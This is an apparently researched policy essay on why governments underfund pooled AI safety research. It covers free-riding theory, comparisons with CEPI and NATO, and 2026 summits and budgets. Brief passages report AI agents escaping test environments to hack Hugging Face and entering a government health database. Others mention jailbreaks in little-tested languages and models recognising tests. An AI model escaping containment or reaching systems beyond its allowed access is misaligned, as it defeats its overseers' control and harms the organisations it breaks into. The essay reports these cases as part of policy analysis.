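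Finally, hardly anyone disputes that poorer countries lack computers and AI specialists, but safety is more contentious, especially when it seems to imply international control. In September 2026, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would not accept any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council against letting dialogue on AI "drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports.

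This last explanation is weaker than it was a few years ago. By November, 32 states had signed a Norwegian and Finnish call for control of the most advanced AI, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Governments increasingly agree that there is a problem, but not on who should have power over the solution. A research fund would need much less agreement about who holds that power than a regulator would.

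Yet even when governments meet to discuss AI safety, they tend to ask for money to widen access to AI. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the Barbados meeting, a Special Summit on AI Safety, closed with a call for investment in AI capacity in poorer countries. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of the chips that run AI models, and urged support for an initiative to keep advanced models under human control.

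All four reasons explain why governments endorse access much better than they explain why any government would pay for it. Most members of this coalition hope to receive money. They can outvote the rich countries in the General Assembly, but contributions are voluntary, so they can't make those countries pay. After two years of speeches and wide sympathy, the UN fund has raised less than the Alignment Project, which has only three governments behind it.

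### Can access money make AI safer?

Some of it can, and the best example is testing in local languages. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* reports that the UN's scientific panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, found that people can get round a model's safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. A model might refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in a language its developers barely tested. Anyone with translation software could exploit that weakness, so native speakers who find it also help people far outside their own country.

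Poorer countries also need people who can respond when an AI system causes damage. High-income countries have 500 teams that handle computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six, according to World Bank figures cited by the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill. If an AI agent broke into a bank in a country without such a team, the attack could last longer and spread to banks elsewhere. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants governments to be able to cut off a foreign model in an emergency. A government can use that power sensibly only if it has staff who can tell that something has gone wrong.

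Trust is a less direct benefit. Companies still run many of the safety assessments of their own products, and poorer countries risk being unable to inspect the systems they depend on, according to The Next Web's (2026) report on the UN panel's July findings. A government that can run its own tests doesn't have to take an American or Chinese company's word for the results. It may also be more willing to accept common rules if it has helped check the evidence behind them.

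A fund could also offer access to computing in return for adopting shared safety tests. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty set up a similar exchange, in which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections, and were promised cooperation on peaceful nuclear technology. Guterres's report ties in-kind help to "shared normative commitments", but it doesn't make safety testing a condition.

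The case against is that most money for access would buy things with no particular connection to safety. A regional pool of chips can run a crop-disease model or a tool for finding weaknesses in other people's software, and training courses teach skills useful for both. Open models add to the problem because anyone who downloads one can try to remove its safeguards.

The fund would probably increase catastrophic risk only slightly, if at all. The minimum capacity in Guterres's plan is far too small to train a model that competes with the best, and criminals can already download open models.

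The more serious objection is that it would do little to reduce the risk either. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports the UN panel's argument that countries could "sidestep many AI risks" by developing narrow systems or adapting open ones. This avoids some risks, such as relying on a foreign chatbot that works badly in the local language. But a country that uses only its own crop-disease model is still exposed to a dangerous system built elsewhere because, as Gill put it, "the risk can travel anywhere".

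Local testers would also struggle with the hardest safety problems. They can check whether a model gives dangerous answers in Swahili or Haitian Creole. But to find out whether it behaves well only because it has recognised a test, they would probably need methods that researchers are still developing and access to the model's inner workings, which companies rarely give to outsiders.

Governments may also fund access to AI instead of safety. A government that gives $20 million to a capacity fund can say it has contributed to international cooperation on AI, and few voters will ask what kind of cooperation. The "AI safety" label on the Barbados summit makes people more likely to confuse access with safety.

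How much funding for AI access helps therefore depends on what it is spent on. If the UN fund ever raised $3 billion, reserving 5% for testing and safety research would provide $150 million, more than four times the Alignment Project's total, and leave 95% for recipients. The reserve would have to be in the fund's founding rules, because a board made up largely of donors and recipients would have little reason to add it later.

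## Does free-riding explain the gap?

Free-riding explains why pooled funds of every kind tend to be too small. It doesn't explain well why CEPI raises 19 times as much a year as pooled AI safety research, because countries can free-ride on vaccine research too. Free-riding would have to be much worse in AI to account for the difference, but in some ways it should be milder.

### How much research is enough?

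The economist Paul Samuelson presented the standard theory of public goods in 1954 (Pickhardt, 2009, *Fifty Years after Samuelson's “The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure”*). It covers goods that people can share without using them up (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Public Goods*), such as a published method for catching an AI system in a lie.

Published research benefits every country at once, so the value of a dollar spent on it is the sum of what it is worth to each country. Samuelson's condition is that a group should keep spending until the last dollar brings its members benefits that add up to exactly one dollar. If the next dollar is worth 40 cents to each of three countries, the group should spend it because the total benefit is $1.20, but no country would spend it for its own benefit alone.

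*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) used this idea to explain why the United States paid so much of the cost of NATO. The same reasoning applies to any group of states with a common goal.

### Five states and one research budget

Suppose five states, A to E, would all benefit from the same safety research. Each state values a total research budget of G million dollars at v·ln(G) million dollars, where v is 50 for A, 30 for B, 20 for C, and 10 each for D and E. With a logarithm, every doubling of the budget is worth the same amount, so each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. One more dollar is worth v/G dollars to a state.

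If A acts alone, it pays until the last dollar is worth exactly a dollar to it. That happens when 50/G = 1, so A spends $50 million. Another dollar would then be worth 60 cents to B, 40 cents to C and 20 cents each to D and E, so none of them pays anything.

No other outcome is stable. If B offered $10 million, A would need to pay only $40 million to reach the total it wants. But the last dollar would still be worth only 60 cents to B, so B would withdraw its offer and A would make up the difference.

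With $50 million already spent, another dollar is worth $2.40 to the five states together. The efficient budget is $120 million, which satisfies Samuelson's condition, (50 + 30 + 20 + 10 + 10)/G = 1. States acting alone therefore buy 42% of the efficient amount of research.

Expanding the programme from $50 million to $120 million costs $70 million and brings about $105 million in benefits, for a net gain of about $35 million. But the cost is hard to divide. If the states pay in proportion to v, A still pays $50 million and gets a much bigger programme, while B pays $30 million for an improvement worth $26.3 million to it. B would rather keep free-riding on the smaller programme, and so would C, D and E.

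A can solve this by paying more than its proportional share. In the table, A pays half of the $120 million and the others divide the rest in proportion to v.

| State | v | Pays acting alone ($m) | Pays under the deal ($m) | Net gain from the deal ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 60.0 | 33.8 |
| B | 30 | 0 | 25.7 | 0.5 |
| C | 20 | 0 | 17.1 | 0.4 |
| D | 10 | 0 | 8.6 | 0.2 |
| E | 10 | 0 | 8.6 | 0.2 |

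All five states are better off, but the deal is fragile. If B dropped out and the others carried on, the budget would fall to about $94 million. B would lose about $7 million in benefits and save almost $26 million.

If every v is halved, A pays until 25/G = 1, so it spends $25 million, and the efficient budget falls to $60 million. States acting alone still fund 42% of that amount. Valuing the research less shrinks both budgets, while free-riding determines the ratio between them. Very low government spending might therefore reflect a severe free-riding problem, or governments might not value the research much.

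This example suggests that free-riding would lead to too little funding, but not almost none, with the largest beneficiary paying.

Part of that result comes from the formula. A plain logarithm makes the first dollars so valuable that some state always pays. If each state instead valued the research at v·ln(1 + G/60), the first dollar would be worth 83 cents to A and less to each of the others. No state would pay, so free-riding would reduce the budget to zero, even though the first dollar would be worth $2 to the group and the efficient budget would be $60 million.

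That is hard to believe about AI safety, at least when a government takes the risk seriously. By Charles Jones's method of valuing lives, a $100 million research programme would be worth its cost to the United States alone if it removed about three millionths of a 1% risk of death for every American. A government that doubts that the risk exists or that the research would work has a low v, which is a different problem from free-riding.

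### Do states really behave like this?

NATO's early spending fits the theory fairly well. The United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence in 1964, while Luxembourg spent 1.7%. Across 14 members, Olson and Zeckhauser found a rank correlation of 0.49 between the size of a country's economy and the share of it that went to defence. Portugal, one of the smallest economies, spent 7.7%, but it was fighting an independence movement in Angola.

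They also found that larger UN members were better at paying their dues in 1961. That pattern has not lasted. The United States now has the UN's best-known unpaid bill, and both the United States and China have been paying the IAEA late. The state that benefits most has a reason to pay, but domestic politics can override it.

NATO's shared pipelines and supply depots provide the most useful evidence for anyone designing a fund. In 1960 the United States had 63% of the members' combined national income and paid 74% of their combined military budgets, but only 37% of the cost of the shared facilities. Olson and Zeckhauser attribute the difference to an agreement that set each country's percentage share of any spending on these facilities, whereas each ally decided its own military budget and paid for all of it.

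The five-state example shows why fixed percentages help. If A has to pay 42 cents of every dollar spent, it wants the budget to grow until 50/G = 0.42, which is about $120 million. B, paying 25 cents, wants the same total, and so do the others if their percentages match their valuations. The states then only have to agree on the percentages, but each has a reason to pretend it cares less than it does. The NATO case also doesn't isolate the effect of fixed percentages, because the depots were in continental Europe and the host countries eventually owned them.

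The funding of smallpox eradication is hard to explain by free-riding. The economist Scott Barrett reports in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) that the campaign received about $98 million in international assistance. Eradication was worth about $150 million a year to the United States alone, mostly because it could stop vaccinating people. The United States could have paid for all the assistance and recovered the money in about eight months. Yet voluntary contributions were "miserly", about a third of the assistance came from compulsory dues to the World Health Organization, and the campaign almost failed.

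The large returns are easier to see now than in the 1960s, when earlier attempts to eradicate yellow fever and malaria had failed. But free-riding can't fully explain the funding shortage, since what one country saved would have covered the bill. Governments can underfund something that would save them money even if they paid for all of it.

### Sums, best shots and weakest links

The five-state example assumes that contributions add up, but many public goods work differently, as Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot*. Suppose five countries put in efforts of 50, 30, 20, 10 and 10. For an **additive** good, such as cutting greenhouse gas emissions, the world gets the sum, 120. For a **best-shot** good, such as discovering how to make a vaccine, it gets only the largest effort, 50, because a worse version of the same discovery is no use. For a **weakest-link** good,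 such as eradicating a disease, it gets the smallest effort, 10, because the disease can spread to the rest from one country that fails to stop it.

Free-riding should be worst for best-shot goods and mildest for weakest-link goods. With a best-shot good, such as a discovery, a country can save its money if someone else is likely to provide it. With a weakest-link good, a country that contributes too little reduces the benefit for everyone, including itself. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this in experiments where people contributed in turn, and the results strongly supported the theory.

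Barrett is more optimistic about best-shot goods, because one determined payer is enough. An American charity, the March of Dimes, paid for research on both of the main polio vaccines, and the whole world uses them. The United States had so much to gain that the work was worthwhile whatever other countries did. Vaccines for tropical diseases have no such payer, since the countries that need them most can't afford the research. The two views are compatible, because best-shot goods attract too little money in general but can still get enough if they matter a great deal to somebody rich.

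With weakest-link goods, the difficulty is instead that countries value them unequally. Suppose the five states must each build one link of a chain, and extra strength costs each of them the same. D and E will spend no more than $10 million each. A, B and C then have no reason to spend more than that, because strengthening their own links would not strengthen the chain. The efficient level is $24 million each. If all five had a v of 24, they would be willing to spend that much without enforcement, provided each expected the others to do the same. When their valuations differ, the richer states may do better to pay for the poorer states' links than to strengthen their own.

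A list by the economist Todd Sandler for the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA, 2023) also includes two intermediate types, "better shot" and "weaker link" goods, for which the second-best or second-worst effort still matters somewhat. These fit AI better than the pure types do.

### Which type is AI safety?

AI safety includes several activities that need different payers.

Alignment research looks like a best-shot good, since one reliable method could help every developer. Blomquist and colleagues put fundamental advances, such as ways to prove mathematically that a system will behave as intended, in this category. But nobody knows in advance which approach will work, so it makes sense to pay for many. If ten independent projects each have a 10% chance of success, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. An eleventh project adds about 3.5 percentage points.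 So before the results are known, alignment research behaves much like an additive good with falling returns. A state that gains a lot from it should be willing to start alone, and a pooled fund would pay for later projects that are worth their cost to the group but not to any single state.

Testing involves both designing tests and running them. Designing a test that a capable system can't fool is similar to alignment research, because everyone can reuse the best design. Running tests is additive, since testers in Kenya who find a dangerous answer in Swahili add to what British testers have found in English. Each government has a selfish reason to check the models its own citizens use, so some of this work will happen without a fund. A fund is most useful for languages and systems that no wealthy government has a particular reason to test.

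Adopting safety methods is closer to a weakest-link good. If four developers use a method for keeping a powerful system under control and a fifth doesn't, everyone is exposed to the fifth developer's system. Blomquist and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about basic monitoring, which they think every country that develops or deploys AI needs. For the most advanced systems, though, only countries with a developer able to build them matter much. A country without one can't be a weak link in training these systems, but it could still be one if criminals there misuse a model.

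| Activity | Closest type | Likely payer | Best use of a pooled fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research and test design | Best-shot, with many attempts | The states with most to gain | More approaches than one state would pay for |
| Running tests | Additive | Each government, for systems its citizens use | Neglected languages and systems |
| Adopting safety methods | Weakest-link | Each developer, with pressure from its government | Help for those that can't afford the methods |

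The last row is the least suitable for a research fund. A company that skips a safety method to save time is unlikely to need a grant, and rules would probably do more to change its behaviour. If the rules cover too few countries, developers may move to places with weaker rules, which Blomquist and colleagues call "regulatory flight".

### Is "global public good" a good label?

In September 2024, a group of leading AI scientists from China and the West met in Venice and called on governments to recognise AI safety as a global public good, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Their statement also proposed funds for independent research on safety and verification. This label gives governments a reason to fund work that companies have too little incentive to do.

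But the label's supporters don't agree on what the good is. Blomquist and colleagues, an Oxford-led group with members in China, Europe and the United States, compared four international statements from 2024. The Venice statement focused on technical safety measures. The others stressed scientific knowledge, the ability to govern AI, or a broader mixture that included development and infrastructure. A government could therefore endorse the label and spend its whole contribution on computing centres.

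The phrase also fits some parts of AI safety better than others. Safety knowledge can be a public good, but the computing clusters and experts' time needed to produce it are not. That knowledge is easiest to share when it doesn't also make AI more capable, as Blomquist and colleagues say of incident reporting and shutdown mechanisms. Advances in reliability are harder to share safely because they also make a system more useful.

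A political objection is that calling safety everyone's responsibility is too lenient on the companies and states that create the danger. Blomquist and colleagues take this objection seriously and cite similar complaints about climate agreements, where poorer countries resisted equal obligations for a problem they had done little to cause. Clean water is a public good for towns downstream of a polluting factory, but it doesn't follow that the towns should pay for the filter. On this view, AI developers should likewise pay to make their own products safe.

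This objection is strongest for adoption and weaker for basic research, where the results may help developers that don't exist yet and no single company can be expected to pay for everything. A government could also tax AI companies and put the money into a common fund, so that developers would pay for the work while it remained a public good. Blomquist and colleagues also worry that companies will invest less in safety research if they expect to be required to share the results.

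### How existing funds get round the problem

Pandemic preparedness and nuclear security have many free-riders, since most countries give nothing to CEPI or the Nuclear Security Fund. Both funds still exist, and neither relies on a single donor for all its money.

Under the basic theory, the largest economy should contribute the most, but the United States has given CEPI less than Norway has. The United States does spend far more on biosecurity at home, which may contribute to the same public good. Norway, as CEPI's host and one of its founders, gets recognition and influence that other countries don't. Such private benefits are important in Olson and Zeckhauser's theory because a state gets them only if it pays, which gives it a reason not to free-ride. Funds can create them in several ways.

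**Seats for donors**, like those on the Pandemic Fund's board, give contributors influence. Barrett describes a similar arrangement in UN peacekeeping, where the permanent members of the Security Council have the most say over missions and pay most of the costs. A drawback, Barrett notes, is that other countries want more power as they pay more. Influence is also worth less to each donor as the number of donors grows.

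**Matching** increases how much each dollar from a state adds to the budget. If other donors promised to add $1.40 for every dollar from state A, A would keep paying until the budget reached $120 million, and its own contribution would still be $50 million. But A has no reason to respond to the offer if it expects the other donors to pay anyway. The Pandemic Fund's co-financing has this weakness, since partners would have provided some of their money without a grant.

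**Club benefits** go only to members that pay. UN DESA gives the Suez Canal as an example of a club that covers its costs through fees, which it can charge because it can turn away ships that don't pay. CEPI mostly gives up this option because its vaccines are meant to go first to the people at risk, not to donors. An AI safety fund could offer its members research computing, places for their staff or early briefings on test results. Withholding the safety methods themselves would be foolish, because a developer in a non-member country could then endanger the members.

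Trade can provide a stronger club benefit. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty that protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with non-members and helps developing members with the extra costs of complying. Barrett credits this combination with persuading developing countries to join. A rough equivalent for AI would be for governments to allow advanced models into their markets only if the developer had adopted agreed safety methods. That would do more to spread those methods than to fund research.

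**Earmarking** gives the donor a private benefit. Olson and Zeckhauser asked how much foreign aid European countries would give if they had no special interest in their former colonies. Their answer, broadly, was that selfish motives make up for some of the money lost to free-riding. Similar motives probably explain the tied gifts to the Nuclear Security Fund and Canada's grants to its own alignment researchers. A ban on earmarks would make each dollar more useful but might reduce the total given.

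Governments that wanted an AI safety fund could copy all of these remedies, and only the trade restrictions might need a new treaty. A lack of remedies therefore doesn't explain the gap well either.

### Is free-riding worse in AI?

States acting alone buy a share of the efficient amount equal to the largest state's share of the total benefits. In the five-state example, that share is 50/120, or 42%. If 100 identical states shared the benefits equally, they would buy only 1%. Free-riding would therefore be a good explanation for the gap if AI safety benefited many countries about equally while vaccine research mainly benefited one or two.

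Free-riding is probably less of an obstacle for AI safety than for epidemic vaccines. Almost every country would suffer from an AI disaster, but the United States has the largest economy to protect and many of the leading developers. Safe and trustworthy products would also help those developers sell abroad. A new Ebola vaccine has much less value for Americans, yet CEPI funds several candidates at once. Blomquist and colleagues mention the possibility that the leading AI states form a "privileged group", meaning that they gain enough from a public good to provide it regardless of what others do.

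The small number of leading AI states should also make cooperation easier. Barrett gives the example of two countries cleaning up a lake they share. Each can threaten to start polluting again if the other does, and the threat is believable because neither wants to clean up alone. With many countries, the threat is less believable, since those that carry it out also harm themselves. For example, other governments went ahead with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change even after the United States refused to take part.

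Competition is the best argument that AI is different. A government may fear that while it spends on safety, a rival will spend on more powerful systems and gain a military or economic lead. Blomquist and colleagues describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all sides would prefer to put safety first but each has a reason not to. The states with the most advanced AI are also strategic rivals, so the small number of important countries helps cooperation less than it would among friendly states.

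To include competition in the example, suppose each dollar A spends on safety also costs its own AI industry a dollar. A then spends until 50/G = 2, which means $25 million instead of $50 million. A's spending would fall to a nineteenth of $50 million only if each dollar of safety research did $18 of damage to its AI industry. Damage that large is conceivable when a company has to delay a valuable product for months of testing, but much less plausible when a university statistician gets a grant to study rare failures.

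Competition therefore explains the slow adoption of safety methods better than it explains the lack of research money. It could still affect funding if safety research took scarce chips or experts away from developers, or if the results helped a rival build better systems. But a $24 million fund, enough for all the shortlisted proposals that the Alignment Project turned down, would hardly slow an industry whose leading companies each take in billions of dollars a year.

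Countries that have AI expertise but aren't in the race could also act as what Blomquist and colleagues call "safety entrepreneurs". The three governments behind the Alignment Project, those of Britain, Canada and Australia, nearly fit this description, although they are American allies and not neutral. Their contributions suggest that competition between the largest powers doesn't stop other countries from paying.

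Free-riding probably keeps these contributions small, and it helps explain why other rich countries have given nothing. But if the largest beneficiary's share is at least as big in AI as in vaccines, and competition adds only a modest cost to research grants, the example leaves two explanations for such a low total. Either governments have a low v, meaning they don't much want to buy this research, or they expect private money to pay for it, which has the same effect on state E as a contribution from state A.

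## Do governments want to buy AI safety research together?

Governments became much more worried about advanced AI during 2026, but they offered hardly any new money for joint research on making it safe. They mostly asked for testing, incident reporting and common rules. Weak demand for research therefore seems to explain much of the gap, even though governments will pay for some other kinds of AI safety work.

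Demand here means willingness to pay, which can be low even when concern is high. Suppose ministers in Norland, the invented donor, think there is a 1% chance of an AI disaster that would cost their country $500 billion. Their expected loss is $5 billion, which is good reason to worry. Someone then asks them for $20 million for alignment research. If they think the research would remove a hundredth of the risk, it is worth $50 million to Norland and they should pay. If they think it would remove only a thousandth, it is worth $5 million and they should refuse, even though they are just as worried about the disaster.

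If demand for AI safety research is weak, governments would likely spend little on it at home as well as jointly, because a government that valued the research but disliked sharing could fund it alone. Leaders would sign statements that commit no money, and officials would struggle to agree on what a joint fund should buy. Free-riding can produce some of the same signs, so no single sign proves that demand is weak.

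### A year of warnings

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the UN General Debate in September 2026, compared with five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. This count measures attention to AI more than fear of it, because a speech asking for cheaper computing counts the same as one warning about losing control of AI. The UN listed fair access among the main topics.

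Recent incidents had given governments specific reasons to worry about AI. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 23 September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

The UN Security Council held its first discussion of safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control, the same day. France, which held the presidency, argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI makes dangerous expertise in biology, chemistry and cyberattacks easier to obtain.

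Executives from three leading AI companies briefed the Council, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes several requests from the meeting. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for fast incident reporting and common standards for measuring what models can do. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to assess the most advanced models. Yoshua Bengio came closest to asking for research when he called for international agreements to promote technical ways of making AI safe by design.

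### What the 21 countries asked for

Two days earlier, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission had issued a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The version the Dutch government published the next day listed 21 countries, and other leaders could still endorse the call.

The leaders made three requests:

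- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses agreed thresholds of capability.

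The call commits no money to research, and the word "research" does not appear in it. Wider access to scientific capacity would cost money, but most of it would go to capacity-building. A new institution would also need a budget, but the leaders asked other governments only to explore the idea, and they did not include research among the institution's jobs.

A research pledge could have been inexpensive. Funding all the shortlisted proposals that the Alignment Project turned down would have cost $24 million, or about $1.1 million for each of the 21 countries. Norway, whose prime minister headed the list of signatories, pledged $106 million to CEPI that same month, so it clearly has no objection in principle to paying for research through a common fund.

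Stanciuc reported that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed the call by 22 September. Whether a country signed is a poor guide to whether it pays for joint research, because Britain runs the only substantial joint fund for alignment research without having signed. Canada and Australia signed the call and support that fund, but the other 19 countries that signed do not support it.

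Britain, France and Japan did sign a later statement, on 9 November, with six other governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. In the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), they agreed to work on a common framework for evaluating advanced models, to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, and to create a public repository, which could include testing methods and results. Neither the United States nor China signed.

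The Paris signatories went further than the September call by agreeing to a shared repository, which is itself a small global public good. A tester in Sierra Leone, one of the nine signatories, could use a method that British staff were paid to develop. But the signatories promised to share only what their institutes and companies would produce anyway, and set aside no money to produce more.

These statements are inconclusive evidence of weak demand, because budgets take time. The Pandemic Fund began in 2022, more than two years after COVID-19 appeared, and only a few months have passed since the incidents of July 2026. But governments have held summits on AI safety since 2023, and joint research funding is still tiny.

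### What governments pay for at home

Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of £66 million ($86 million) a year and more than 100 technical staff, according to its *About* page. Its budget is about five times the Alignment Project's average annual funding from all backers. The institute tests leading models before and after release, advises ministers and does its own research.

Outside researchers receive a small part of this. The institute advertises more than £15 million in grants, which probably overlaps with the Alignment Project's original budget. If all £15 million came from the institute's own money and covered two years, grants would make up about 11% of its spending. Some of its grants are for other subjects. The institute's *Grants* page lists a separate scheme with 20 projects on how society can withstand AI-related disruption, for example in financial markets and energy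 grids.

Other institutes started with much less. Congress provided up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024, and Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years, about $7 million a year. These founding budgets may have changed since.

Free-riding does not easily explain the American figure of $10 million, because the largest beneficiary should pay for a substantial programme even if nobody else contributes. American science and defence agencies fund some relevant work outside the institute's budget, but $10 million is still very little compared with what the country stands to gain.

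Together, these three institutes have had about $103 million a year. Pooled funding for AI safety research is $17.6 million, equal to about 17% of that, whereas CEPI's income is equal to about 1.5% of estimated American spending on biosecurity. The comparison is rough, since biosecurity covers far more than vaccine research and the AI figure includes companies' money. But it suggests that governments, which spend little on AI safety, are not unusually reluctant to pool what they do spend.

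Britain is a partial exception. Its government wants to buy safety research, as ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme shows, but mostly buys it alone.

The October 2026 Budget followed the same pattern. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) put the total for AI safety and British technology firms at more than £700 million. About a sixth of this, £120 million, is additional funding for the AI Security Institute. The government did not say how many years this funding covers. If spread over four years, it would raise the institute's annual budget by 45%, to £96 million.

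HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) assigns the £120 million to testing, research and technical standards. Another £70 million is for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and £60 million is for investing in British AI companies. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain could not "rely entirely on technology built overseas". This money buys protection and industry that voters can see at home, while a method that makes every country's AI a little safer has no such local benefit.

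### What Washington and London want

The United States has opposed new international bodies for AI all year. Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* that American officials would press G20 members not to create AI oversight bodies. Three weeks later, Michael Kratsios warned the Security Council against a "drift toward global governance". The G20 did agree on principles for new technologies at a meeting in North Carolina, but these favour faster innovation, investment and economic growth, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026).

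A government that opposes oversight of AI may still support research. A fund that only awarded grants would have no power over American companies, and the United States has accepted a narrow arrangement with China on AI incidents. But American officials have given no sign of wanting to pay for such a fund, and they might fear that it would gain wider powers later.

Britain takes nearly the opposite view of international rules. In September the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to broker a global AI agreement. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that he was presenting the country as an honest broker.

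By 30 November the plan was called the Manchester Compact and had four parts: human intervention when AI goes wrong, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent safety checks, and safeguards against misuse. Burnham is still asking other governments to support it, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center of 2027* (2026). The AI Security Institute is due to propose standards for discussion before the G20 leaders meet in Miami later in December.

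Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham's government wants this agreement enough to put it ahead of a dedicated AI law at home, despite pressure from Parliament. Yet none of the agreement's four parts requires anyone to pay for research. The omission is significant because Britain already has a working system for finding and judging alignment proposals and could have invited other G20 members to contribute to it.

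The compact may not succeed. On 4 December, Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report based on Politico's coverage, listed American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable among the obstacles. Britain may have left funding out of the compact to avoid giving reluctant governments another reason to refuse, though a small research fund might have been easier to agree on than the rest of it.

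### What would a fund deliver?

CEPI can tell a finance minister that it is trying to produce a licensed vaccine against a named virus, but an alignment fund has no equally clear product. Bengio told UN News in July that science cannot currently guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable (Global Issues, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, 2026). A fund could not honestly promise such a guarantee by 2031.

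Alignment grants have milestones of a kind, since the British institute pays researchers in stages. But a team can complete every experiment on time and learn nothing that makes AI safer. A government deciding whether to join a fund needs to know whether the whole field is getting closer to something useful.

Some parts of alignment research could have better milestones. For example, to test a method for finding hidden faults in AI models, such as a tendency to give false answers on one topic, researchers can plant faults and count how many the method finds. The stages could roughly follow those of vaccine development.

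| Stage for a vaccine | Possible stage for a fault-finding method | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal studies | It finds planted faults in small models | Small models may be easier to examine |
| First small trial in people | It works on a leading company's current model | The company has to grant access |
| Large trial | Independent testers plant faults in secret, then count hits and false alarms | A capable model may recognise the test |
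| Regulator's approval | Several national institutes agree to use it | No regulator approves such methods |
| Monitoring after approval | Institutes compare its results with incidents in real use | Companies hold most of the records |

Vaccine developers also rely on indirect measures, as Valneva did with antibodies. Regulators accepted this because they had reason to think that enough antibodies would protect people. Nobody has similarly good reason to think that faults planted by researchers resemble those that arise during ordinary training, so a method could find 95 of 100 planted faults and still miss a serious one that arose in training.

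Measuring rare failures offers a clearer milestone. Researchers could test a model 100,000 times, predict how often it will fail, and compare that prediction with the failure rate over 100 million real requests. If they predict one failure per million and the company records about 100 failures, the method has worked. A minister could understand that result, and other researchers could check it.

Alignment results may also become obsolete sooner than vaccines do. A test that works on today's models may fail on the next generation, whereas a chikungunya vaccine still works after a company releases a new product. A fund would therefore be buying continuing research, which is harder to persuade governments to fund than a single finished product.

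The lack of a product can't be the whole explanation, because governments regularly pay for research with uncertain results, including through Horizon Europe and CEPI itself. Uncertainty is probably a bigger obstacle to starting a new international fund than to continuing an established programme, because ministers have to justify the new fund from scratch. Clear milestones would help them do this even if the final goal stayed vague.

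### Plenty of applicants

A shortage of projects does not explain why governments pay so little. The Alignment Project received about 13 applications for each of its 60 grants. The response made the UK AI Security Institute optimistic about what the field could do with sustained support.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. Applicants at first had to write only a short proposal for a grant of up to £1 million, so they had little to lose by applying. Some probably relabelled work they already wanted to do as alignment research. The count also doesn't show how many of the rejected proposals were good.

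The shortlist of 101 is a better measure because the institute's staff had already judged those proposals. But the staff then helped improve them, so a larger fund would need more of these specialists, who are scarce, as well as more money.

The applications therefore support a modest expansion, but they don't show that the field could use a budget like CEPI's. At the Alignment Project's average grant size, $340 million a year would pay for about 580 projects, nearly six times as many as reached the shortlist. More money would attract more researchers over time, and some would need expensive computing, but a fund that tried to spend that much in its first year would have to accept many weak proposals.

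Researchers' demand for grants is also weak evidence of governments' demand for research. The UK AI Security Institute had plenty of applicants but still thought a similar programme was unlikely in 2026.

### Do governments want something else?

On a more generous reading, governments want AI safety and are willing to pay for it, but they prefer rules, testing and technology of their own. Most of the evidence from 2026 fits this. The September call, the Paris Declaration and the Manchester Compact are largely about rules and testing. Britain favours testing, cyber defence and domestic companies in its budget.

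The Netherlands, which signed both the September call and the Paris Declaration, has similar priorities. Its strategy for international work on AI aims to strengthen competitiveness, increase "AI sovereignty" and ensure safe and responsible use, according to NL Digital Government. The strategy favours joint investment in AI industries and the networks around them, but relies on international norms and standards for safety.

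These preferences make sense for an individual government. Companies bear much of the cost of complying with rules. By testing models, a government learns about the ones its own citizens use, and domestic technology brings jobs and some independence from the United States and China. Rein Tammsaar, an Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, said in July that developing countries in particular fear being left behind.

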